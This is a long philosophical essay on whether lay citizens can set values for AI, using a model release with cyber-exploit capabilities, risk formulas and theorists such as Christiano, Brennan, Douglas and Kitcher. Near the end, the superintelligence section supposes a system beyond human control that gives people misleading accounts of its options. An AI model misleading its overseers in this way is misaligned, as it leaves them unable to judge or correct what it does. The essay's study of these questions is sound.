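# Whether lay publics can set values for AI whose consequences they cannot foresee

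## What it means for the public to set values for AI

Developers and governments have to decide what advanced AI systems should aim at, what people may use them for and how much danger to accept for their benefits. Many proposals for governing AI would give part of these decisions to a lay public, meaning people with no professional knowledge of AI, whether a whole population or a sample of it. Usually, citizens would supply the value judgments (what matters, how to weigh it against other things and how much risk is acceptable) and experts would supply the facts. Critics object that nobody can rank priorities without knowing what the systems can do and what pursuing each priority would mean giving up. Defenders answer that organisers can inform citizens first, or that citizens can revise their instructions once they see the consequences.

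### A release decision

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release a model called Astra. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cybersecurity capabilities and promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further evaluations confirmed those capabilities. OpenAI wrote on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

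Attackers and defenders both want that ability, and OpenAI holds that models of this kind should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had planned to keep the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers and had warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. Anthropic had been more restrictive with its Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's announcement on his blog and thought that giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

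Some of the questions in such a decision are factual: whether the model can break into well-defended systems, how often the safeguards stop attackers and honest engineers, how fast defenders can repair the flaws the model finds, and how soon attackers will get something similar elsewhere. Others are questions of value: how much help to defenders would justify a given amount of harm to victims, and whether it is fair that a company picks who gets the strongest tools.

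Suppose one safeguard setting stops 95 of every 100 attempted attacks and wrongly blocks 2 of every 100 legitimate requests, while a stricter setting stops 99 and blocks 20. Engineers can measure all four rates, but deciding whether stopping four more attacks in every 100 is worth blocking 18 more legitimate requests in every 100 takes a value judgment. A sensible judgment also depends on further facts, such as how many attacks and legitimate requests arrive and what a successful attack does.

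OpenAI's own procedure also doesn't fully separate facts from values. Whether Astra reaches the "Critical" level is a factual question, but someone had to decide what level of ability requires stronger safeguards, and that decision depends on how much harm they consider tolerable. Slowing down in August, before the evidence was in, also required a value judgment that an unnecessary delay was the lesser mistake.

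### Four things a public might set

A developer or a government could ask a lay public to decide what goes into a model constitution, how much risk to accept, which uses of AI to permit, or how fast to develop it. Each of these decisions requires citizens to know different things.

A model constitution is a written statement of the values and rules by which a developer trains an AI model to act. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, building constraints into a system, and a normative part, deciding what the constraints should be. The training technique works whether philosophers or the people affected by the constitution draft it. According to Steingrüber and Baum, the drafters must identify the reasons that bear on each situation, judge how strong they are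 and combine them into a verdict. These reasons come from law and manners as well as morality, so taking food from a supermarket's bin, for example, may be morally fine but still illegal.

Citizens who wrote such a document would therefore need to know which of its clauses conflict in practice, what the trained model does when they conflict, and what benefits people would lose under each rule. For example, a rule against discussing software flaws would also prevent the model from helping a hospital technician repair one.

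Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that someone is prepared to accept for a benefit. To set one for Astra, a citizen would want to know roughly how likely a serious attack is if the company releases the model and how likely it is otherwise, since attackers have other tools. They would also want to know who would suffer and what defenders would gain. OpenAI's threshold does not supply this information, because it describes what the model can do rather than how likely anyone is to be harmed.

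Questions about which uses of AI to permit are closer to ordinary experience. *What Do We Want From AI?* (John P. Nelson, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) gives examples: whether AI should diagnose and prescribe without human oversight, whether firms may use it to nudge workers without their noticing, and whether a military drone may decide to fire. To decide the first, citizens would need to know how the system's error rate compares with a doctor's, and they would need some idea of which patients bear the errors and evidence on whether a human overseer catches them. They already know what it is like to be a patient, which is some help in deciding.

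The pace of development is probably the hardest of the four. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as reasons for more urgent work on monitoring and containment. To judge whether companies should slow down, citizens would have to know what safety work a delay would allow, which benefits it would postpone, and whether competitors at home and abroad would slow down too. The last requires a forecast, which may change with the answer citizens give.

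### Christiano's division of labour

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, describes in some detail how citizens might choose ends and leave the means to others. In *Rational Deliberation Among Experts and Citizens*, Christiano (2012) concedes that law and policy are too intricate for most citizens to master in the time they have, since they already have jobs and following policy closely would be a second one. He therefore gives citizens the part of the work he thinks they can do, which is choosing the society's "basic aims". These aims are all the values that people hold for their own sake and the trade-offs between those values, and they include limits on what the state may do in pursuit of its goals. Political parties assemble packages of aims, voters choose among the packages, legislators bargain and write laws, and administrators carry the laws out. Experts study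 which means work and filter out theories that have no serious support in their field.

Christiano defends this division of labour by arguing that people come to understand values and their own interests through daily life, but do not learn economics that way. If they control the aims, he argues, they largely control the society. He also thinks a choice of aims is more likely than a scientific theory to reflect the background of whoever makes it, so people have more to lose from being excluded from that choice. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he adds that modern societies have no public standard of moral expertise. Some people may well judge values better than others, but citizens disagree about who those people are, and an official ranking would favour some people's interests over others'.

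To set values for AI, citizens must decide how much of one value to give up for another when the two conflict, and do so precisely enough to guide policy (Christiano 2019, *Democracy, Participation, and Information*). An instruction to make AI "safe and useful" would be too vague, but one that sets the maximum share of legitimate users that safeguards may turn away might be precise enough.

In Christiano's scheme, experts work out which trade-offs the world imposes, and citizens need that information before they choose the aims. It reaches them through a chain of people whose knowledge partly overlaps. An economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or an informed journalist, who explains it to everyone else. Christiano later came to think that choosing the aims was not enough, and that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are pursuing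 those aims and some way to respond when they lose that confidence.

It is easy to see why the scheme looks suited to AI. Technical knowledge is scarce, and the line that Steingrüber and Baum draw between the normative and the technical problem falls almost where Christiano draws his. They also explain why the normative side might call for public participation. Reasonable people disagree about how an AI should behave, and about whether such questions have a single right answer, so a developer cannot justify its rules by proving them correct. The consent of those affected might stand in for the missing proof. (Steingrüber and Baum are not sure that it would, and they lean towards arrangements that mix expert and public judgment.)

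Christiano's account of citizens' role fits AI less well than it first appears. Voters can dismiss a legislator who ignores their aims, but they cannot dismiss the staff who train a model. Christiano's citizens also do less than some AI proposals would ask. Ivanković (2015) observes in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that they are mostly in the position of consumers, because they pick from packages that parties have prepared. Citizens drafting a constitution for an AI model would have to write the package themselves. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, doubts that voters could choose even the aims without knowing a good deal of social science.

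### What experts know and what nobody knows

One of the two kinds of ignorance that can hinder citizens is a knowledge gap, which experts could close because they know what citizens don't. By September 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws with little guidance, and knew which way the safeguards were likely to err. Most people didn't know these things, but a competent engineer could have explained them in an afternoon.

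Shared uncertainty means that experts, like the public, do not know the consequences. For example, nobody can say whether wide access to models like Astra will help attackers or defenders more over several years. That depends on how fast organisations repair their software, on what criminals and states attempt, and on models that do not yet exist.

Before citizens judge, they receive a briefing made up of written material and expert testimony. A briefing can narrow only the gap between what experts know and what citizens know. Where experts are uncertain too, citizens can at most learn from it that the experts do not know or that they disagree. Research and experience may reduce that uncertainty later. In early August, OpenAI did not know whether Astra had reached the critical level, so no briefing that month could have given citizens the answer, but one could have by 1 September.

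The four things a public might set differ in how much of what citizens don't know is known to someone else. When citizens judge a medical use, people who have tested the system already know much of what they don't. A larger part of what citizens don't know about the pace of development is something nobody knows.

### How a mini-public and a deliberative poll run

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lottery to mirror a population and make recommendations on a question; a citizens' assembly is one kind. A sponsor, often a government, first sets the question. Organisers then draw the members at random, making sure that the group matches the population on characteristics such as gender, race, income, education and region, as Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Clicks to Consensus*. The members spend an extensive period studying the briefing and questioning experts, discuss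 the question among themselves, and deliver joint recommendations to policymakers. Ireland has used the method on abortion and same-sex marriage. In British Columbia and Ontario, assemblies' proposals on electoral reform went to referendums, and voters learned about the assemblies' reasoning mainly from the press. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues regard this as a mistake by British Columbia's government.

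A deliberative poll produces a distribution of considered judgments, the views that individuals hold after briefing and discussion. Participants do not have to agree on anything, whereas a mini-public produces a common text. The political scientist James Fishkin began to develop the method in the late 1980s and ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Pollsters give a questionnaire to a random sample, followed by balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the material in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. The pollsters compare the two sets of answers and may also survey a control group that did not take part. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado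 law on automated decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre on democracy and development.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can only partly settle whether a lay public can set values for AI. A philosopher can show whether a value judgment presupposes a certain fact. But philosophy cannot establish what large numbers of citizens are likely to do, as Christiano says of his own project. Philosophers can describe what citizens would have to be like for an arrangement to be just and rational, and social scientists have to find out whether real citizens are like that.

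Experiments come closer to answering that second question. If participants in a deliberative poll change their answers and a comparable control group does not, the briefing and discussion probably caused the change, rather than the week's news. The researcher still cannot tell whether the later answers are better, or whether a different briefing would have moved people the same way.

The cases in which companies and governments asked the public about AI have no control group, but they show which questions the organisers were willing to ask and what they did with the answers. An experimenter working without a sponsor who has something at stake would not learn either.

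Surveys reach far more people but mostly record their first answers. Nelson calls an opinion poll a snapshot because views of a new technology may change quickly as people learn about it, though the values behind those views tend to hold steady. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech and physical safety and over 80 per cent supported privacy. This is good evidence of common ground, but it is little help in deciding how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety.

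Historical cases include the consequences, which the other evidence mostly lacks. Nelson writes that societies introduced regulation and similar tools for cars, pharmaceuticals and plastics only after severe harm. Where people set limits earlier, historians can check who insisted on them and how the limits held up once the effects became known. But nobody can observe what stricter or looser limits would have done, and people can dispute how closely AI resembles any of these technologies.

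## The argument that values cannot be chosen without technical knowledge

### Brennan's and Himmelreich's objections

Jason Brennan doubts that citizens can choose even a society's aims, because aims compete with one another. In his post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he allows that people might think about the most general principles of justice without any social science, though he adds that philosophers dispute even this. Political parties, however, campaign on more concrete aims, such as protecting the environment or raising economic growth. Brennan argues that nobody can form a reasonable view about which of these to put first without knowing the opportunity cost, meaning how much of one the country would lose by pursuing the other. Working that out takes a great deal of social science, which most citizens don't know.

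Brennan compares Christiano's citizens to the owner of a yacht, who chooses the destination while the captain sails. He uses the comparison mainly to argue that voters, unlike the owner, cannot tell whether they have arrived. The comparison also illustrates how the choice of a goal can depend on what reaching it involves. An owner who prefers Bermuda to Haiti may change her mind when the captain tells her that Bermuda is four days further, with a storm on the way.

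Brennan also thinks that many citizens reason badly about values even when they have the relevant facts, because bias, party loyalty and the lack of any reward for careful thought affect their views of right and wrong as much as their views of economics. As evidence, he says that many students in introductory political philosophy courses cannot grasp the basic issues even though their grades depend on it. This evidence seems weak. Such a course tests whether students can explain and criticise theories, and someone could fail it and still know how much privacy they would give up for safety.

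The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made the best-known case against extending public participation to AI in particular. His *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. One objection directly concerns competence, as he calls such participation "morally myopic" and expects it to create oversights and moral problems of its own. He also raises competence when arguing that the demand for participation has weak grounds. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he lists worse-informed decisions among the drawbacks that participation would have to justify, alongside the money and time required. His other objections concern redundancy and injustice.

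Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive but still think it worthwhile, because people can no longer opt out of AI systems in medicine, finance and the courts. That is a reason to give people a say, but it doesn't show that they would choose well. Himmelreich, who also doesn't want to leave the choice to engineers, concludes that societies should make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

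### The argument in steps

The objection from missing knowledge can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice of values can guide an AI developer only if it says how much of one aim to give up for another, and how much risk to accept.
2. Nobody can reasonably make such a choice without knowing roughly what the systems can do, what each aim costs and what harms might follow.
3. This knowledge is technical, and the lay public does not have it.
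4. Therefore the lay public cannot reasonably choose values for AI.

Christiano accepts the first premise, since he wants citizens to decide the trade-offs between their aims. Some recent proposals for AI don't engage with the second. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, answers the complaint that citizens lack expertise by giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. But the dispute is about whether residents can judge an acceptable risk without the experts' knowledge. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) does better, because it disputes the third premise on the grounds that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on problems of similar complexity after organisers supplied the missing knowledge.

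Christiano published his replies two years before Brennan's post and addressed them to other critics, but some of them apply here. The two disagree mainly about how much citizens need to know. Brennan starts from the claim that citizens must know something about trade-offs and concludes that they need "tremendous social scientific knowledge". The yacht owner has to know that Bermuda is four days further, but not how the captain worked that out. Christiano similarly thinks that citizens can use conclusions they could not have reached themselves, provided that someone exposes the bad ones.

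Christiano relies on competition among parties, interest groups and experts to do this. If a party bases its programme on science that specialists consider seriously deficient, rivals and specialists have a reason to say so, and citizens hear what he calls "alarm bells". Citizens can then learn that no competent expert would defend a claim, although they still cannot settle a dispute between two competent camps of experts.

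How well this works for AI depends on whether outsiders can check the claims. Much of the knowledge about a new model is held only inside the company that built it, and a rival expert cannot easily challenge an error rate without access to the model. Christiano concedes that people who rely on shortcuts can be manipulated when they are not paying close attention. His reply is therefore more convincing for economics, where many independent researchers work with public data, than for an unreleased AI system.

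### What one aim costs in terms of another

Missing facts can undermine a value judgment in at least three ways. The simplest, which Brennan describes, is that people do not know what they would have to give up to get what they want. In the release example, the stricter safeguard setting stops four more of every 100 attacks but blocks 18 more of every 100 legitimate requests. How many legitimate users lose out for each extra attack stopped depends on how common attacks are.

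If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 requests include 100 attacks and 99,900 legitimate requests. The stricter setting stops four more attacks and turns away about 18,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 4,500 for each additional attack stopped. If one request in ten is an attack, the same setting stops 400 more attacks and turns away 16,200 more legitimate requests, or about 40 for each. The ratio differs by a factor of more than 100, although the safeguards and the citizen's values are the same in both cases. A citizen who says "put safety first" without knowing how common attacks are hasn't really chosen between these two trade-offs.

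She could reply with a conditional instruction to accept up to 500 blocked requests for each extra attack stopped. That would select the looser setting in the first case and the stricter one in the second, and she could give it without knowing how common attacks are. Christiano's citizens do something like this when they draw up a schedule of trade-offs. So the second premise is too strong if it means that people can never state a value before they know the facts.

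But her figure of 500 also depends on what she thinks an attack does. She may have been thinking of stolen passwords, and might accept 50,000 blocked requests to stop an attack that would close a hospital. She could add that condition, and then others for attacks on power stations and banks. The list would soon be too long for anyone to work through, and most of it would cover situations that will never arise. In practice, people need facts to decide which of these conditional questions are worth answering.

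### Inductive risk

Facts also enter value judgments through uncertainty. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid this judgment, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and somebody has to decide when it is strong enough. We would want much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

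The release of an AI model is a decision of this kind, and a little arithmetic shows what citizens would contribute to it. Let B be the benefit if the model turns out to be safe, H the harm if it does not, and p the probability of harm. Staying with the current situation counts as zero. The expected gain from release is then

(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is positive only when

p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the highest probability of harm at which release is still worthwhile. It is 1% if H is 99 times B, and 10% if H is 9 times B.

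Two citizens could accept the same expert estimate of 3% and agree about what an attack would do to its victims, yet still disagree about release. The more cautious one thinks this harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, so for her the expected result of release is a loss of 2B, and she opposes it. The bolder one thinks the harm is 9 times as bad, so he expects a gain of 0.7B and supports release. Learning more about the model need not change either view, because they differ only in how they weigh the harm against the benefit. Defenders of public participation seem to have this sort of question in mind when they say that experts have no special claim to decide.

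The formula leaves out some things a citizen might care about. It treats a small chance of a great harm as equivalent to a larger chance of a proportionally smaller one, which many people would reject. It also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A citizen who objects to putting hospital patients at risk for the sake of software companies might refuse a release that passes the test. But these objections are further value judgments, and they don't give experts a larger part in the decision.

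The zero point is more troublesome, because it is correct only if no harm occurs when the company withholds the model, and attackers may have other tools. Suppose the same harm has a 2.5% chance of happening without the release and a 3% chance with it. Release then adds half a percentage point of risk. The cautious citizen's expected benefit is 0.97B, and the added expected harm is 0.5% of 99B, or about 0.5B. By her own values, she should now support release.

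AI companies already reason in this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many of them assess "marginal risk", the difference a system makes compared with some baseline, but their baselines differ, and some compare the system with human performance. It also notes that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds like OpenAI's. These thresholds include neither p nor H, which citizens would need to apply the formula.

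#### When nobody knows how large the harm is

H combines a fact about what would happen, such as how many hospitals would close and for how long, with a value judgment about how bad that would be. The two citizens could arrive at 99 and 9 only because they agreed about what would happen. If the true damage might be ten times smaller or larger than they assumed, their limits change as follows.

| Damage compared with what they assumed | Cautious citizen's limit | Bolder citizen's limit |
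|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.2% | 53% |
| As assumed | 1% | 10% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The estimate of 3% now falls inside both citizens' ranges. The cautious citizen should accept the release if the damage is small, and the bolder one should reject it if the damage is large. Their values have not changed, but without knowing the size of the damage, neither can tell which choice fits those values.

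If experts could say how likely each level of damage is, the citizens could use the average damage. With equal odds on the three levels, the average is 3.7 times what they had assumed, and the bolder citizen's limit falls from 10% to 2.9%. He would then narrowly oppose the release he used to support. This change comes almost entirely from the worst case, so his decision depends heavily on whether its odds are one in three or one in thirty.

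If the citizens only lack knowledge that experts have, experts can give them the odds. If nobody knows the odds, an engineer could apply the formula no better than the two citizens could. People could still decide how to act when they can't put an upper limit on the harm, for example by refusing any release whose damage nobody could reverse. That is a value judgment about uncertainty, and they can make it without a figure for H.

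### Outcomes nobody has listed

The formula assumes that people know which harm they are worried about. But some consequences of a technology are unforeseen, so nobody can have formed a preference about them specifically. The calculation includes no probability or size for these consequences, so they do not affect the result.

Christiano gives an example from outside technology. For a long time, people did not recognise that free-wheeling sexual talk in an office could intimidate and silence the women who worked there. Some of the women may not have clearly understood this themselves. The concept of sexual harassment, and knowledge of its effects, took a few decades to develop. Christiano argues that people sincerely devoted to freedom and equality could have created an oppressive workplace without realising it. If he is right, citizens with admirable values could approve rules for an AI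 system and overlook an entire kind of harm.

This also weakens a common argument for consulting the public, which is that an AI will treat people better if they choose its rules, because they know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that those who rely on this idea have to show that it holds for AI and that people would end up better off. It is plausible that a person knows best how a doctor should speak to her, but much less plausible that she knows best about effects she has never experienced and nobody has described to her.

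Still, the women in the harassment example presumably already wanted to work without intimidation, but lacked an account of how the office talk produced it. Once they had that account, they could apply their existing values to it, so the example does not show that their values were missing. A general value can cover outcomes that nobody had in mind, just as an old law against fraud covers fraud committed by email. An unforeseen outcome therefore often delays a value judgment without making it impossible.

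Some outcomes would be harder to deal with this way, because the technology might change what people want. If children grew up learning mostly from AI tutors, they might value being taught by a person less than their parents do, and it isn't obvious whose preference should count. Experts have no method for settling this either. They might think of more possible outcomes than lay people, but engineers are likely to think mainly of engineering failures. In Christiano's example, the people who experienced the harm directly were not specialists in anything.

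### Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government, which he calls futarchy, that strictly separates values from facts. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and traders in betting markets bet on which policies would raise it. If the market prices clearly indicate that a proposal would increase expected welfare, the proposal becomes law.

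To decide whether a company may release a model, the government would open trading in two conditional contracts. Both pay according to the welfare measure some years later, but one applies only if the model is released and the other only if it is not. The government cancels all trades in the contract whose condition is not met. If the release contract trades at 62 and the other at 60, traders expect welfare to be higher with the release, and the government permits it. Anyone with relevant knowledge that the prices do not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, which corrects the prices.

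Voters in this system would not need to know whether Astra can break into a hospital, or even that Astra exists. Their representatives would have to agree on the measure, and traders would handle the factual questions. If people can choose values without knowing the facts under any system, they should be able to under this one.

But the welfare measure has to specify how much each outcome counts against the others. Suppose a measure adds a point for each 1% rise in productivity and subtracts points for security breaches, and traders expect a release to raise productivity by 2% and cause 300 more breaches. If the measure subtracts a point for every 100 breaches, the release lowers welfare by one point, but if it subtracts a point for every 200, the release raises welfare by half a point. Hanson's system would relieve representatives of predicting how many breaches a policy will cause, but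 to choose sensibly between these weights, they would still need to know what a typical breach does to people.

They would also have to decide what to measure and when. A count of reported breaches might fall because security had improved or because companies had become more secretive, and choosing a measure requires a view about which is more likely. A measure taken after three years would miss damage that appears after ten, so choosing a sensible date requires some idea of how quickly the damage appears. As in the release formula, an outcome that the representatives left out would count for nothing. Here, though, a policy that raised the measure slightly would pass automatically, even if it did serious unmeasured damage.

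Market prices would also probably understate the danger of a catastrophe that would destroy the market, because a trader who correctly predicted it could not collect her winnings and so would have little reason to bet on it. Hanson's proposal reduces the factual knowledge that citizens need, perhaps by a lot. But the knowledge they still need is the kind Brennan was asking about, because choosing weights means choosing trade-offs.

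### Value judgments inside expert findings

If facts and values are hard to separate, that is a problem for experts as well as for the lay public, because what experts present as technical findings may contain value judgments that nobody authorised them to make.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument from the final acceptance of a hypothesis to the earlier stages of research. She argues that wherever an error could harm people, scientists have to consider that harm when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret their results. She takes her examples from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. Wrongly counting the doubtful slides as cancerous overstates the danger and may lead to needless regulation, while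 wrongly counting them as healthy may leave people exposed to the chemical.

People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in one of 20 attempts. An evaluator might report that the model can break in, report that it cannot do so reliably, or spend another month looking for better instructions to give it. Her choice will depend partly on whether she worries more about missing a danger or about raising a false alarm.

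In a later paper, *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas compares an expert with someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. A false alarm may injure people in the rush to get out, while a delay may leave them to burn, and a responsible person considers both. Douglas thinks experts should do the same, but should use values only to judge how much the remaining uncertainty matters. An expert may ask for stronger evidence because a mistake would kill people, but may not ignore evidence because she dislikes the conclusion it supports.

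Experts could reduce this problem a good deal by reporting probabilities, as the release formula assumes they do. The evaluator would report "3%", and each citizen would compare that with her own limit. But Rudner anticipated this proposal and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the claim that the probability is 3%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. An evaluator who thinks the risk is between 0.5% and 2%, and whose employer wants a single number, has to decide whether to report a higher or lower figure in that range.

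If an expert overstates a risk out of caution and the citizens do not know it, they may count the caution twice. Suppose her best guess of the risk is 0.8%, but she reports 2%. A cautious citizen whose limit is 1% will then oppose a release that his own values would have allowed.

The philosopher Dan Hicks doubts that inductive risk is the main problem. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (Hicks 2023) describes how regulators in the 1970s and 1980s divided their work in two. Scientists did "risk analysis", calculating the probability and size of a hazard, and political appointees did "risk management", deciding what to do about it. Officials could then treat every question about the consequences of error as a matter of risk management. In Hicks's view, the division broke down because reasonable experts disagree. On almost any question, someone can make a competent case for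 a different method, more data or another explanation, so an interested party with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to support it and continue the political dispute as a dispute about science.

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk warns that if politicians set goals based on research that already contains scientists' value judgments, those judgments will limit democratic debate from the outset (quoted by Hicks in *Defusing the Democracy Defense*). For example, a panel of citizens may never hear about a model that an evaluator has classified as "not critical".

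Definitions can have the same effect. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that this treats other kinds of work as less important. It also argues that leaving physical tasks out of a definition, as some researchers do, expresses a view about which abilities matter. If citizens instructed a company to stop before it built AGI, the company's definition would determine when the instruction applied.

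Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, write that early risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems, established levels of risk that society accepted, and that engineers still judge safety-critical systems against them. AI has no such levels. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have bypassed democratic processes and set their own risk tolerances, distorted by talk of an arms race and speculation about existential risk. Many people in those organisations would deny that their fears are speculative. But even if the fears were justified, that would not refute the charge that they are setting a tolerance for risk on other people's behalf.

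#### Who should make these judgments

One response is to require experts to use the public's values. According to Hilligardt's *Science as Public Service*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder holds that value judgments in science are legitimate if they match the public's views. An evaluator following this rule would lean towards caution only as far as the public would want her to. The difficulty is that the public must have views about risk before the experts have finished informing it. Philip Kitcher, who defended a similar position earlier, proposed finding out those views through well-informed public deliberation, with deliberative polling as a model.

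Such deliberation could not cover every judgment. Hicks cites the philosopher Eric Winsberg's observation that climate modelling involves thousands of choices that scientists could have made differently, many of them hard to find in old parts of the models. Hicks supports public participation but thinks that in everyday research people also have to rely on scientists as their representatives, and that scientists deserve this trust only if they are both competent and responsive to the interests of the people who depend on them. He uses a pesticide as his test case. Scientists employed or paid by the industry produce most of the research that pesticide regulators use, and Hicks argues that their competence is not enough if they are not responsive to the public's interest in whether the product causes cancer.

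Hilligardt gives experts more freedom. She compares scientists with civil servants, who constantly interpret vague instructions and balance conflicting goals without a vote on each decision. She thinks the institution as a whole must be legitimate, and that a scientist may sometimes go against the public's expressed views if her assigned role and the principles of public institutions justify it. This is probably the best defence of expert discretion, but Hilligardt restricts it to publicly funded and regulatory science and excludes commercial research. It could cover a government institute that tests AI models, but not OpenAI's staff when they test their own.

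The four-step argument therefore doesn't establish that experts should choose the values. That conclusion also requires that experts choose better or have a better right to choose, and the connection between facts and values supports neither claim. It shows that citizens lack some of the facts they need to make value judgments, and that experts' factual judgments depend on values others may not share.

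Someone could still argue that experts deserve a larger say because they would make fewer mistakes. Estlund (2009), in *Debate*, shows that Christiano has some trouble ruling this out. Christiano objects to unequal votes because they would signal unequal concern for people's interests. Estlund replies that extra votes for the educated might only signal that their judgment is sounder. He still opposes such votes, because people could reasonably object to any particular choice of who counts as wise. That objection is easy to imagine with AI, since many of the people who know most about a model work for the company that profits from it.

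### Chimpanzees and superintelligence

A stronger version of the objection comes from discussions of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. Chimpanzees could not govern humanity for their own benefit, however cleverly they organised themselves, because they understand almost nothing of what humans do. On this view, humans would be in the same position towards a superintelligence, so a citizens' assembly on its values would be pointless.

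Much of the force of this comparison comes from chimpanzees' lack of control over humans. Chimpanzees want food, space and the company of other chimpanzees, and someone running a sanctuary can learn a lot about their preferences by watching them, but they cannot make humans act on those preferences. If humans could not make a superintelligence act on their instructions, the quality of those instructions would hardly matter. However, the failure would lie in the engineering or in the decision to build the system, and it would not show that people had chosen the wrong values.

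Part of the comparison does concern values. A chimpanzee can want to be free of pain, but it cannot have a view about whether a hospital should test a vaccine on a few animals to protect the rest, because it cannot understand the choice. A superintelligence might likewise present humans with options whose consequences they could not grasp even after a patient explanation. Humans might still be able to apply their general values, as in the harassment example, but they would have to trust the system's account of what each option involved. If that account were misleading, they could approve something they would have hated had they understood it.

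Experts face both problems too. The difference in understanding between an AI researcher and a bus driver would be small compared with the difference between either of them and such a system. A researcher who could not follow what the system was doing would have to trust its explanations, just as the bus driver would. Experts do have a special role in working out whether anyone can control such a system, and citizens should want their answer before deciding anything else. If the answer is no, the remaining value judgment is whether to build it at all. People would have to make that judgment while humans were still in charge, and researchers would not know the consequences any more than the public would.

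## The reply that citizens can be informed first

The objection that citizens know too little applies to people who have not yet been briefed. Defenders of public participation reply that what citizens want now matters less than what they would want if they knew more.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky points out that someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked without really helping him. Fred wanted the diamond all along, so a single fact, the diamond's location, is enough to show what he would choose if he knew it.

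AI is a harder case, because people would need many facts, would still disagree once they had them, and might change their values as they learned. Philip Kitcher, James Fishkin and Eliezer Yudkowsky each propose a way to find out what informed people would want.

### Kitcher's tutored preferences

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asks how a democracy should decide which research to fund. In *Organizing Inquiry* and the chapter that follows it in his book, he rejects what he calls "vulgar democracy", which would fund whatever a majority would vote for as things stand. He expects it to favour quick benefits and a few fashionable topics. He imagines instead a group of ideal deliberators who represent every viewpoint in the society and go through these steps:

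1. They learn what each line of research could lead to. Each of them works out how it bears on goals she already has, then lists the outcomes she wants and how much she wants them. These are her tutored preferences.
2. They explain their lists to one another, revise them in light of other people's needs, and settle on a common list, by vote if necessary.
3. Experts with no personal stake estimate how likely each project is to produce the outcomes on the list.
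4. A neutral arbitrator combines the list with the estimates and draws up a research programme for each possible budget.
5. The deliberators choose a budget and a programme.

Suppose the citizens' list gives 10 points to an AI system that detects cancer early and 30 points to a dependable way of containing dangerous models. If the same money would buy a 60% chance of the first or a 25% chance of the second, the expected values are 6 and 7.5, so containment is the better choice. As in Christiano's scheme, citizens supply the weights and experts supply the probabilities. But Kitcher's citizens study the possibilities before they set the weights, and they see what each budget would buy before they make the final choice. This largely answers Brennan's complaint about opportunity costs.

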